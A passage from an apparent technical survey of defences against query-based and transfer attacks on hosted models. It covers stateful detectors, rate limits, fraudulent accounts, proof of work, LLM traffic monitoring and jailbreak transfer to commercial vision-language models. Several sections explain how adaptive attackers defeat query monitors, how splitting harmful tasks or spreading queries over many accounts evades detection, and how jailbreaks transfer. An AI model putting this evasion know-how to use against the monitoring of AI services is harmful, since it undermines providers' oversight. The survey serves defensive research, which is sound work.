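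These slightly different networks share most of their weights, so they are likely to share adversarial examples too. Training the members separately does not solve the problem, because adversarial examples often transfer between separately trained networks, as in the surrogate attack on Google's service. Switching between members does not stop an image that fools all of them. Averaging their scores can even help an attacker find such images, because the average falls most when a change works on many members at once.

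Choosing a model at random protects more if the models fail on different inputs. If there are five models and no image fools more than one of them, a single attempt succeeds at most 20% of the time. But an attacker who can resubmit an image that fools one model has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts. The defence is therefore more useful where the attacker gets only one attempt, or where a failed attempt has serious consequences for the attacker.

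## Detecting attacks from the pattern of queries

A stateful defence records past queries and acts only when a new one looks like part of an attack, whereas noisy or altered replies affect every customer. The defence relies on query-based attacks sending many near-copies of one image. It does not change the model, so the same adversarial examples still fool it.

### Why attacks leave a trace

The query-based attacks described earlier all compare the model's outputs on slightly different versions of an image. Even those that start from an unrelated photograph must finish within ε of the original, and any two queries within ε of the original are within 2ε of each other.

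Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, found that consecutive queries from three attacks on ImageNet photographs were on average 20 to 380 times closer together in ℓ2 distance than two randomly chosen photographs. A transfer attack prepared entirely on a surrogate model sends no such series of similar queries to the target, so a stateful defence cannot detect it.

### The parts of a stateful defence

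Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, break these defences down into common parts. Apart from the classifier itself, the main ones are:

- a feature extractor, which turns each query into a compact description;
- a query store, which holds the descriptions of past queries, either for each account or for all customers together;
- a similarity test, which decides whether a new query is too close to stored ones;
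- a response, such as rejecting the query or banning the account.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the approach. The table compares its design with three later ones. PIHA is another defence for images, and IIoT-SDA protects malware detectors in industrial equipment.

| Defence | Features | Similarity test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
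| Chen, Carlini and Wagner | output of a trained encoder | distance to the 50 nearest queries | ban the account |
| Blacklight | hashes of rounded pixel values | hashes shared with the nearest query | reject the query |
| PIHA | hashes of a blurred image's colours | hashes shared with the nearest query | reject the query |
| IIoT-SDA | output of an encoder for program code | distance to the 11 nearest queries | reject the query |

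### A learned encoder with nearest neighbours

Measuring the distance between pixel values is the simplest way to compare two images, but it would require the service to keep a full copy of every customer's images, and the distance can be large even when the images look the same. For example, brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05 moves it by 0.05 × √3,072, or 2.77, in ℓ2 distance.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore trained a small neural network, the encoder, to turn each image into 256 numbers. Training minimized

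‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, 10 − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²),

where e₁ and e₂ are the encodings of an image and an altered version of it, and e₃ and e₄ are those of two different images. The first term pulls the altered version towards the original. The other pushes different images apart until their encodings are at least √10, or about 3.2, from each other.

For each new query, the detector finds the 50 closest earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances. If the average is below a threshold, the service can ban the account and clear its query history. The threshold is set so that 0.1% of the training images would trigger a detection if a customer sent them all in random order.

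In a test of two targeted label-only attacks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.05, the label-only version of NES made 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections, while the Boundary Attack made 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both attacks were detected once every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries. Both still succeeded every time, because this defence only makes the attacker open new accounts.

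Adaptive attackers in the tests altered every query before sending it, for example by rotating the image or changing its brightness. These attacks still triggered at least a hundred detections each on average. A detector based on pixel distance, with the same false positive rate as the learned encoder, had a threshold of 5.07. When the alterations moved images by an average of 5.10, just above that threshold, the learned encoder produced six to eight times as many detections as pixel distance did.

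### Blacklight's fingerprints

Blacklight uses hashing instead of a trained encoder. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string that reveals nothing about the data, and even a tiny change to the data produces an unrelated string. This would normally make hashes useless for finding near-copies. Blacklight gets around the problem by rounding the image and hashing it in many small pieces:

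1. It sorts each colour value, on the scale from 0 to 255, into bands 50 levels wide.
2. It lays out the image as one long row of values and hashes every run of 50 neighbouring values (20 for CIFAR-10) together with a secret random number.
3. It sorts the hashes numerically and keeps the top 50 as the image's fingerprint.
4. It rejects the query if more than 25 of these hashes also occur in the fingerprint of a single earlier query.

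The bands absorb most small changes, since raising a colour value by one level moves it into another band only about once in 50 times. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values and 3,053 overlapping runs, each value belongs to at most 20 runs, so a value that changes band replaces an average of only 0.33 of the 50 hashes in the fingerprint. Because Blacklight sorts the hashes, it picks mostly the same runs from two near-copies of an image. Attackers who don't know the secret number can't tell which runs it will pick.

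Li, Shan and colleagues tested five targeted attacks on four kinds of image, and Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. The table shows the results for ImageNet. ECO is a score-based attack that searches without estimating gradients.

| Attack | Median queries without a defence | Attack queries detected | Mean queries before first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECO | 3,066 | 99.9% | 2 |
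| NES, scores | 10,213 | 97.6% | 3 |
| HopSkipJump | 12,625 | 98.3% | 7 |
| Boundary | 69,509 | 94.9% | 48 |
| NES, labels only | over 100,000 | 95.2% | 6 |

When the service rejected every query that Blacklight detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. This is weak evidence for handwritten digits, because four of the five attacks failed on most of those images even without a defence. On CIFAR-10, the older defence detected less than 2% of attack queries, because it clears its record after each detection and then needs 50 more queries before it can detect another. Attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded on 78% to 100% of images against the older defence and on none against Blacklight.

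Blacklight wrongly rejected fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. It also took only a few milliseconds to compare a fingerprint with 100,000 stored ones, whereas comparing one photograph pixel by pixel with a million others took 23 minutes. Each fingerprint takes up 1,600 bytes, so a million need 1.6 gigabytes. The service can delete the stored fingerprints every day or two to save space. An attacker could pause after each rejection until the next deletion, but even the fastest attack would then need 1,092 deletions on average, or about three years if they happen daily.

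Attacks that need very few queries are harder to detect. Li, Shan and colleagues simulated such attacks by keeping only some of the queries from recorded attacks. With 50 queries, Blacklight still detected at least 89% of each kind of attack. With 10, it detected all of the ECO attacks but only 48% of the Boundary attacks and 31% of the label-only NES attacks. DPAttack needed only about 20 queries on commercial services.

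### The trade-off between detection and false positives

A looser similarity test detects more attack queries but also rejects more honest ones. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed this trade-off in a simple model with three assumptions:

- Honest images are well spread out, each scattered slightly around its own whole-number point.
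- The defence rounds every value to the nearest whole number, and detects a query if the result is the same as for an earlier query.
- The attacker takes an honest image and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation β.

If an image consists of a single value, the detection rate is at most

1 − 2·[1 − Φ(1/(2β))]·(1 − α),

where Φ is the normal distribution function and α is the false positive rate, the share of honest images that round to another image's number. The formula describes the defender's best case, an image that lies exactly on a whole number. The attacker's noise then has to exceed 0.5 to change the rounded value.

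If α is 0.1%, the defence can detect at most 98.8% of attack queries with noise of β = 0.2, 68% with β = 0.5, and 38% with β = 1. The defender could catch larger steps by rounding more coarsely, into bands four units wide, which would raise the limit for β = 1 to 95%. But each band would then contain four different honest images, so once a customer had submitted one of them, the service would reject the other three.

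Hooda and colleagues also prove a bound for any feature extractor that roughly preserves distances. The bound is not very informative about ordinary attacks, because it falls well below 100% only when the attacker's noise is about as large as the average distance between honest images, and attack steps are usually far smaller. It is also based on false positives for one pair of images, while a real service compares each query with every query it has stored. If one pair of honest images in a billion matches by chance, a service that stores a million queries will reject about 0.1% of honest queries.

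The defences Blacklight and PIHA were tested on samples of up to a million images. At every noise level, detecting more attack queries meant rejecting more legitimate ones, and larger noise made this trade-off worse. On ImageNet, both defences did poorly once the noise exceeded 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But larger noise also made the attacker's gradient estimates less useful for fooling the model.

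The assumption that honest users send widely varied images fails for a fixed camera, which may send thousands of nearly identical frames. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight on 100 sequences of attack queries on ImageNet images and 100 sequences of camera stills. With its default settings, Blacklight detected all 100 attacks but also flagged 96 of the camera sequences. After they tuned its settings for overall accuracy, it flagged none of the camera sequences but detected only 41 of the attacks.

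Attackers can exploit the other side of the trade-off. In 2023, Feng and colleagues showed that adaptive attacks could raise success rates from near 0% to almost 100% against all four defences in the table of designs.

### Judging groups of queries

Later defences use evidence that is harder to hide than the similarity of two queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity is above a low threshold. An attacker's queries gradually form a large connected group, while most queries from honest users remain alone or in small groups.

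The defence scores each group by adding up the similarities along its links. Suppose an attacker keeps the similarity between queries down to 0.3, low enough to pass Blacklight's test. After 200 queries, the group has 199 links and a score of about 60. Two nearly identical photographs from honest users, with a similarity of 0.9, score only 0.9. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high scores, and a neural network trained on the shapes of past attacks then classifies each of these groups as an attack or not.

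Li, Zhang and colleagues used four image datasets to test six attacks, including adaptive versions that followed the 2023 strategy and used feedback on which queries each defence rejected. They measured false positives on frames from 100 videos of faces.

| Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks | Honest video frames rejected | Mean queries before first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 77.6% | 31.7% | 5 |
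| PIHA | 87.7% | 23.7% | 5 |
| Query Provenance Analysis | 4.1% | 0.2% | 20 |

The detection delays in the last column are for ordinary attacks. In the same tests, Blacklight detected only 3% of the Boundary Attack's queries on ImageNet, compared with 95% in its designers' tests. The designers used a targeted version of the attack and the later tests used an untargeted one, which may explain part of the difference.

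The adaptive attackers did best against the new defence on CIFAR-10, where Square succeeded on 20% of images. Some of those attacks finished within ten queries, before there was a group of queries to detect. An attack as fast as DPAttack could often finish before the defence reacts, though nobody has tested one against it. The adaptive strategies came from earlier work on defences that compare individual queries, so these results are weaker evidence about attackers who try to disguise a whole group.

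*AdvQDet* (2024) trains a better feature extractor, starting from CLIP's image encoder, and reports average detection rates of 97% within three queries and 99% within five. Its tests included adaptive attacks, including one that exploited the CLIP encoder itself. *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) proposes a detector that learns from the changes between successive queries rather than from the images themselves.

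### The order of scores over time

Lee and colleagues use the model's scores to distinguish an attack from a camera that sends similar images. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier scores, so the scores tend to drift in one direction. Scores for the camera's images should rise and fall without a pattern.

Their defence works in two phases. It first collects groups of similar queries, using a hashing scheme like Blacklight's with coarser bands and random rounding. Once a group has 15 queries, it takes the scores for the label that the model gave the first of them, and applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether values in a series depend on earlier ones. If the test considers only neighbouring scores, it computes

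Q = n(n + 2)ρ²/(n − 1),

where n is the number of scores and ρ is the correlation between each score and the next. With 15 scores and a correlation of 0.6, Q is 6.6. Unrelated scores would produce a value that high only about 1% of the time, which is below the defence's limit of 2.5%, so it reports an attack. With a correlation of 0.3, Q is 1.6, which unrelated scores would reach about 20% of the time, so the defence lets the group through.

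In the test with 100 sequences of each kind, the defence detected every attack and raised no alarms for camera stills. Lee and colleagues also hid attack queries among 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 stills.

| ImageNet test with mixed queries | Attack queries detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 54% | 0% |
| Two-phase defence | 100% | 6% |

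These figures are averages over five attacks, and the new defence's false positive rate was 9% for the Boundary Attack. The paper defines this rate in one place as the share of honest queries that the defence detects, and in another as the share of detected queries that are honest. If the first definition is right, a rate of 6% means that about 420 of the 7,000 honest queries triggered a detection, which is far too many for most services. The rate could also be higher for other cameras, since the scores may drift when a scene changes gradually, for example as it gets dark.

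The evidence on adaptive attackers is limited. Lee and colleagues ran adaptive versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary on 20 images from each of two datasets, and only against the similarity phase. Neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries, but with 20 images the true success rate could be as high as 14%. These attackers also seem to have been weak. On CIFAR-10 they failed on every image even against Blacklight, whereas adaptive versions of the same two attacks succeeded on 82% and 98% of images in the tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues. Lee and colleagues did not test attackers who try to hide the correlation between scores. Detection took an average of 45 queries on ImageNet, and DPAttack often needs fewer.

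### Monitoring language model traffic

Similar methods exist for text. *Proactive Detection of Query Based Adversarial Scenarios in NLP Systems* describes a detector that looks for suspiciously similar series of queries to a text classifier, and reports that it detected over 99.9% of several known attacks.

Companies that sell access to large language models also watch for patterns across many queries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. The three campaigns involved over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. Many of the prompts, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst, looked harmless individually. They stood out because tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts,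 all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Similar prompts alone would be weak evidence of an attack, because honest companies also send many prompts built from one template. Anthropic also used network addresses, shared payment methods and the timing of requests. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but does not report how many honest customers its detectors flagged. The campaigns were attempts to copy a model, so they provide little evidence of how well such monitoring would detect someone searching for a jailbreak.

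An attacker can split a dangerous task into questions that have little wording in common, so a monitor for harmful requests has to judge what a series of prompts could accomplish together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) provides tests for defences that examine a user's past prompts and the model's answers, within one session and across several.

Keeping a history of queries does not help if each query looks harmless. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that keeps a running total of how harmful each turn of a conversation seems. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, but the monitor raised an alarm in only 829. Even if every alarm was correct, the monitor missed at least two thirds of the successful jailbreaks.

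Automated searches for jailbreaks are easier to notice. The attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) took about 660,000 queries to develop one jailbreak, and many of them were flagged. According to the paper, many services would probably ban such an attacker, and monitoring batches of queries may detect the attack where checking each exchange separately does not.

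## Rate limits and attackers with many accounts

Detecting an attack helps only if the service can then stop or slow the attacker. Most services apply limits and penalties to individual accounts, and one attacker can have many accounts.

### What a provider can count

A provider can base its limits on four things:

- requests, whatever they contain;
- flagged requests, whether flagged for their content or for their similarity to earlier queries;
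- money, since every paid query adds to the attacker's bill;
- identities, meaning the email address, phone number, payment card, device or official document behind an account.

When a customer reaches a limit, the provider can slow its replies, refuse some requests, suspend the account for a while or ban it.

A common way to limit requests is the token bucket. Each request uses up one token from the account's bucket, and new tokens arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full. If the bucket holds 100 tokens and gains 100 a day, an account can send 100 requests in a burst but can't average much more than 100 a day for long, whether it belongs to an attacker or a busy customer.

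Penalties for flagged requests fall more heavily on attackers, but filters also flag some honest requests. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of honest requests at random, and a customer sends 1,000 requests a month. If one flag leads to a ban, the customer has a 63% chance of being banned within a month. If the provider bans only after seven flags in a month, the chance falls to about one in 12,000, but attackers also need fewer accounts. RayS, which made 244 flagged queries in the median attack described earlier, would use up 244 accounts under the one-flag rule and only 35 under the seven-flag rule. Real mistakes also cluster on a few customers, such as those with fixed cameras, instead of being spread at random.

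Li and colleagues, who designed Blacklight, prefer to reject each detected query and leave the account open. An honest customer flagged by mistake then loses one reply, and the defence doesn't depend on finding all of an attacker's accounts. This approach works only if the service detects nearly every attack query. Li and colleagues also considered sending misleading replies to suspected attackers, but this takes more computation and record-keeping.

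### From a limit per account to a price per account

Suppose an attack takes 2,000 queries and the service allows each account 100 a day. One account needs 20 days, and 20 accounts need one day. In general, Q queries with a daily limit L and A accounts take

T = Q/(L·A) days.

If each account costs p, an attacker who wants to finish within T days pays about Qp/(LT) for accounts. The limit therefore makes faster attacks more expensive. At $5 per account, the attacker pays $100 to finish in one day but only $5 to finish in 20 days.

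The attacker can also reuse the same 20 accounts for another attack every day, which lowers the cost to $3.33 per attack over 30 days. The attacker has to keep buying accounts only if the provider keeps closing them.

The next table applies the limit of 100 queries a day to attacks from earlier sections.

| Attack | Queries | Days with one account | Accounts needed to finish in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
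| DPAttack on commercial image services | about 20 | 1 | 1 |
| RayS on a ResNet-50 | 328 | 4 | 4 |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | about 660,000 | 6,600 | 6,600 |
| Label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues | 2.7 million | 27,000 | 27,000 |

With one account, the slowest of these attacks would take 74 years. The limit does not stop DPAttack, which needs only 20 queries. Even if the service allowed each customer just one query a day, an attacker with 20 accounts could finish in a day. For image classifiers, rate limits mainly stop slow attacks that faster ones have already replaced.

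### The Sybil problem

Sybil accounts are accounts that one party controls while pretending to be many users. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term, which comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. The paper concerns computer networks with no central operator. Such a network may store copies of a file with several participants, but this gives no protection if the participants are all the same party.

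Douceur argued that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, one party can pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination. Without such an authority, participants can test strangers only by setting tasks that use up computing power, storage or bandwidth. The tasks have to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so a party with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants, rounded down. If the tests don't all happen at the same time, the party can reuse its resources from one test to the next and pass as any number of participants.

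A company that hosts a model is a central authority, so Douceur's argument doesn't rule out reliable accounts. But those accounts are only as reliable as the evidence the company collects. If it asks only for an email address, it can't tell 20 customers from one customer with 20 addresses. Phone companies, banks and governments have better evidence, which the company can use. The price p of an account is then roughly what the cheapest accepted evidence costs the attacker.

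### Separate and shared query stores

The 2019 defence by Chen and colleagues stores each account's queries separately and closes the account after a detection. They therefore measured the resources an attack needed by the number of accounts it used up. Their most effective adaptive attack succeeded on 76% of images, with an average of 13,400 queries and 97 detections, or about 138 queries per account.

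They also estimated how much time or money an attacker would need to run this attack from one account without ever being detected, assuming the attacker knows in advance which queries would trigger a detection. If the service keeps queries for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait 97 times for the record to expire, which takes 9,700 hours, or more than a year. If it keeps the latest 10,000 queries instead, the attacker has to pay for enough other queries to replace them each time. At Google's 2019 price, that comes to about $1,500, compared with $20 without the defence.

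An attacker with many accounts does not have to pay either price. Buying 97 accounts is cheaper than spending $1,500 on queries if each account costs less than about $15. The protection from keeping a separate store for each account therefore depends on the price of an account.

Closing an account also gives the attacker information, because it shows that a recent query looked too similar to earlier ones. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker could learn roughly 5.6 bits per account about the secret encoder used to compare images. If the service waits to close the account until its query count reaches the next power of two, the attacker learns at most about 4.4 bits, but a direct attack may then need only half as many accounts.

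Blacklight compares each query with past queries from all accounts. Spreading an attack over 20 accounts gives no advantage, because the queries still match each other. But honest customers' queries can match too, for example when two people submit the same popular picture. Chance matches also become more common as the store of past queries grows, so sharing one store among 1,000 equally active accounts can cause up to about 1,000 times as many wrong rejections of honest queries as keeping a separate store for each account.

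### What the three-year estimate assumes

Li and colleagues based their three-year estimate on five targeted attacks against a CIFAR-10 classifier, each run 100 times. After every rejection, the attacker waited for Blacklight's next deletion. The times in the table assume one deletion every 24 hours.

| Attack | Mean deletions needed | Mean queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,092 | 1,125 | 3 years |
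| Boundary | 2,285 | 6,160 | 6 years |
| ECO | 5,132 | 5,133 | 14 years |
| NES, scores | 11,471 | 12,695 | 31 years |
| NES, labels only | 65,837 | 67,099 | 180 years |

HopSkipJump made about one query a day, so the three years mostly reflect the number of queries it needs. At the same pace, a 20-query attack would take about three weeks. Nobody has tested DPAttack this way, and its low query counts are for untargeted attacks, which are easier than targeted ones.

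The estimate is also for a single image. Blacklight only matches similar images, so an attacker could work on 1,000 unrelated images at once and finish them all in about the same three years. The three-year estimate assumes that the attacker deals with rejections only by waiting. The adaptive attacks by Feng and colleagues succeeded against Blacklight almost every time without waiting for deletions, so the estimate doesn't show that every attacker needs that long.

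### Networks of fraudulent accounts

AI companies have reported large numbers of Sybil accounts used for distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Anthropic disclosed three such campaigns in February 2026 and has also accused operators linked to Alibaba of running a larger one between 22 April and 5 June. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) gives the figures from Anthropic's letter to a US Senate committee.

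OpenAI reported a campaign in July 2026 to extract its models' hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign.

The last column shows how much accounts would add to the cost of each exchange at an illustrative price of $5 per account.

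| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account | Account cost per exchange | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 | $0.008 | Anthropic |
| Alibaba-linked operators | about 25,000 | 28.8 million | about 1,150 | $0.004 | ChinaTechNews |
| Extraction of OpenAI's reasoning, two days | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 | $1.25 | Johnson |

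The Alibaba-linked accounts each averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which many honest users exceed. A limit of 100 a day would hardly have affected them. In the campaign against OpenAI, each account averaged two prompts a day, so no practical limit per account could have stopped it.

But spreading queries so thinly is expensive. If accounts cost the same in both campaigns, each prompt in the OpenAI campaign would cost almost 300 times as much as each exchange in the Alibaba-linked one. So a provider can raise an attacker's costs by detecting heavily used accounts, even if the attacker can always replace them.

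These figures come from the companies that made the accusations. Johnson notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence when it linked a core part of the campaign to people working for Moonshot. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and says distillation is common across the industry. Alibaba had not responded to Chen and Zhang's request for comment.

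Bans alone did not end these campaigns. Anthropic found that new accounts replaced banned ones, and that one reselling service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The service mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect. Some networks also reached Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, so even a store of queries from every account at Anthropic itself would miss part of the traffic. Anthropic now shares technical signs of such campaigns with cloud providers and other AI companies.

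OpenAI tries to ban whole networks of accounts at once. It bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on an OpenAI statement. OpenAI says it wants the networks' operators to get less material, more slowly and at a higher cost. If a replacement account cost $5, replacing 20,000 banned accounts a week would cost the operators $100,000 a week.

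Fees and account prices deter only attackers who have to pay them. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a secondhand summary of Anthropic's later findings, mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys. In those cases, other people may have paid for the queries.

### Identity checks

A provider can make accounts more expensive by asking for evidence that is hard to duplicate. In early November 2026, OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the routes it says fraudulent accounts exploited most often.

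Some checks apply only to more sensitive access. In 2025, OpenAI began to require a government-issued ID from organizations that wanted to use certain advanced models through its programming interface. According to its help page, *API Organization Verification*, one ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. An attacker with one ID would need almost 24 years to verify 97 organizations. An attacker with 97 people's IDs would have to wait only for the checks themselves, so even this rule can be met by getting another ID for each account, though an ID is much harder to get than an email address.

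These measures also burden honest customers, who have to hand over personal documents. Some have no document the provider accepts. Limits on devices and cards can also affect families or colleagues who share them. 机器之心 reports that during a wave of bans in November 2026, some users complained of losing accounts they had used only for themselves. OpenAI had not explained the bans at the time, so it is unclear how many were mistakes. In an earlier case, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" and took 11 days to apologize and restore the account.

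### Proof of work

A service can also require customers to do some computation for each query, without needing to know who they are. Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed this for email in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*. In a common version, the service sends the customer a random number c, and the customer has to find a number n such that the hash of c and n starts with k zeros in binary. Hashes are unpredictable, so the customer has to keep trying values of n. This takes about 2ᵏ attempts on average, while the service can check the answer with a single hash.

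Opening more accounts doesn't reduce this work, because every query needs its own solution. But like Douceur's tests, the work has to be easy enough for the slowest device an honest customer uses. Suppose a phone can compute a million hashes a second and an attacker's graphics processor can compute a billion. With k = 20, one query takes the phone about a second and the attacker about a millisecond. Two thousand queries would take 35 minutes on the phone and two seconds on the attacker's processor.

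A puzzle hard enough to deter the attacker could make the service unusable for others. If the graphics processor costs $1 an hour to rent, a puzzle must keep the processor busy for 36 seconds to cost the attacker one cent. The same puzzle would take the phone ten hours. A one-cent fee would cost the attacker the same amount and spare the phone's owner the wait. Puzzles that need a lot of memory can reduce the graphics processor's advantage.

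The service can also give harder puzzles to customers whose queries look like an attack. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues (2022) set the difficulty by how much information a query reveals about the model. They report that this increased the effort of copying a model by up to 100 times, while ordinary users needed at most about twice as long. But if the difficulty depends on an account's earlier queries, an attacker can get easier puzzles by splitting the queries among more accounts.

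## Transfer attacks that need no queries to the target

Query limits and detectors that flag similar queries hinder attackers who learn from the target's replies. In a transfer attack, the attacker does all or most of the learning on a surrogate model and may not need to query the target before sending the finished input. Success depends mainly on how similar the two models are and on whether the attacker needs a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer will do.

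### Why one model's adversarial examples fool another

Two accurate classifiers for the same task agree on most inputs, so their decision boundaries are often close together. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites measurements in which two models' boundaries were closer to each other, on average, than the inputs were to the boundaries. A change that moves an image well past one boundary will therefore often move it past the other. However, *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives a task on which adversarial examples don't transfer between linear and quadratic models.

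The leading explanation for why attacks transfer between models, from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), is that models learn the same brittle patterns from their data. These patterns help predict the label, but a small change to the image can reverse them. In one experiment, researchers slightly altered images so that a network mistook them for another class, labeled them as that class, and trained a new network on them. The new network classified many unaltered images correctly, so the small changes must have carried real information about the classes. Networks trained on different samples of the same data are likely to learn the same patterns.

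How a model is trained also affects how well attacks transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found poor transfer between a network trained on labels and one trained to recognize altered versions of the same image. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that targeted attacks transferred far better from surrogates with a little adversarial training, perhaps because such models rely on patterns that more networks share. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains transfer by how networks represent features internally. Many features share the same dimensions, so changing one disturbs others, and models that arrange their features similarly have similar weaknesses.

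Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why some attacks don't transfer at all. Suppose a network computes f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of x. A second network can compute exactly the same function with the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, for any invertible matrix Q. Every altered input then has the same effect on both networks. But an attacker who adds a vector δ to the internal representation changes the first output by w·δ and the second by w·(Qδ). If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the strongest such attack on the first network has an average effect on the second of only

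√(2/(πH))

times the original size, and it is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. With H = 4,096, that is about 1.2%.

Their experiments with language models fit this. Attacks that fed optimized vectors directly into a model almost never worked on other models. Attacks made of ordinary text did transfer between models that accept both images and text, though a single text's success rate could range from 0% to 100% depending on the target.

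### Surrogates trained on the target's replies

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) built a surrogate from the target's labels alone. The attacker labels a few images by querying the target and trains a network on them. The attacker then adds a copy of each image, shifted slightly in the direction that most affects the surrogate's output, gets the target's labels for the copies and retrains. The training set doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

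They tested this on a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained networks for customers. Starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, they trained a surrogate that recognized only 67% of test digits, yet 78.7% of the adversarial examples made with it fooled the target. Starting from 150 standard test digits raised the success rate to 84.2%. With 800 queries to each target, the success rate was 96.2% against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.9% against one hosted by Google.

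These were easier targets than a company's own image classifier. Papernot and colleagues had trained the target models through their own accounts, whereas Google, as Ilyas and colleagues point out, trained Cloud Vision on its own large dataset. The perturbation limit was also large, at ε = 0.3. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that Amazon's service used logistic regression, which had already failed under smaller changes in the 2014 experiment on 3s and 7s.

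The attack uses queries only to train the surrogate. Papernot and colleagues altered 10,000 test digits, so 6,400 training queries would average 0.64 per digit. A query budget for each attacked image doesn't account for these queries, because the attacker can finish them before choosing an image.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) similarly trained one open language model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Jailbreaks developed on the imitator after this training worked better on the original than jailbreaks developed on the imitator before it. At 100 queries per account per day, collecting the answers would take one account 520 days or 520 accounts one day. The instructions are harmless, so a filter for harmful requests should not flag them.

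### Public surrogates against commercial vision-language models

An attacker who uses a public surrogate model needs no queries to the target before the real attempt. Many recent tests of this kind target vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The attacker alters one picture so that the model describes a different picture, which the attacker chose in advance.

Transfer attacks that use no queries long failed on commercial models. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested AttackVLM without queries, and it succeeded on at most 2% of images. Their attack, M-Attack, uses three public versions of CLIP as surrogates. At each step, it takes a random crop of the picture and changes the crop's pixels so that the surrogates' internal description of the crop moves closer to that of the target picture. Cropping puts recognizable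 details of the target picture into the perturbation, and most attacks failed without it.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that successive crops gave nearly perpendicular gradients, so the steps partly cancelled (*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*). M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of ten crops. The IAU-FOA attack also matches small regions of the two pictures. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested it on five commercial models in August 2026 (*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*). The table gives results for ε = 16/255, or about 0.06.

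| Attack | Public surrogates | Target | Image pairs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 3 CLIP models | GPT-4o | 100 | 95% |
| M-Attack | 3 CLIP models | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 78% |
| M-Attack | 3 CLIP models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 29% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 4 CLIP models | GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 60% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 4 CLIP models | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100 | 61% |
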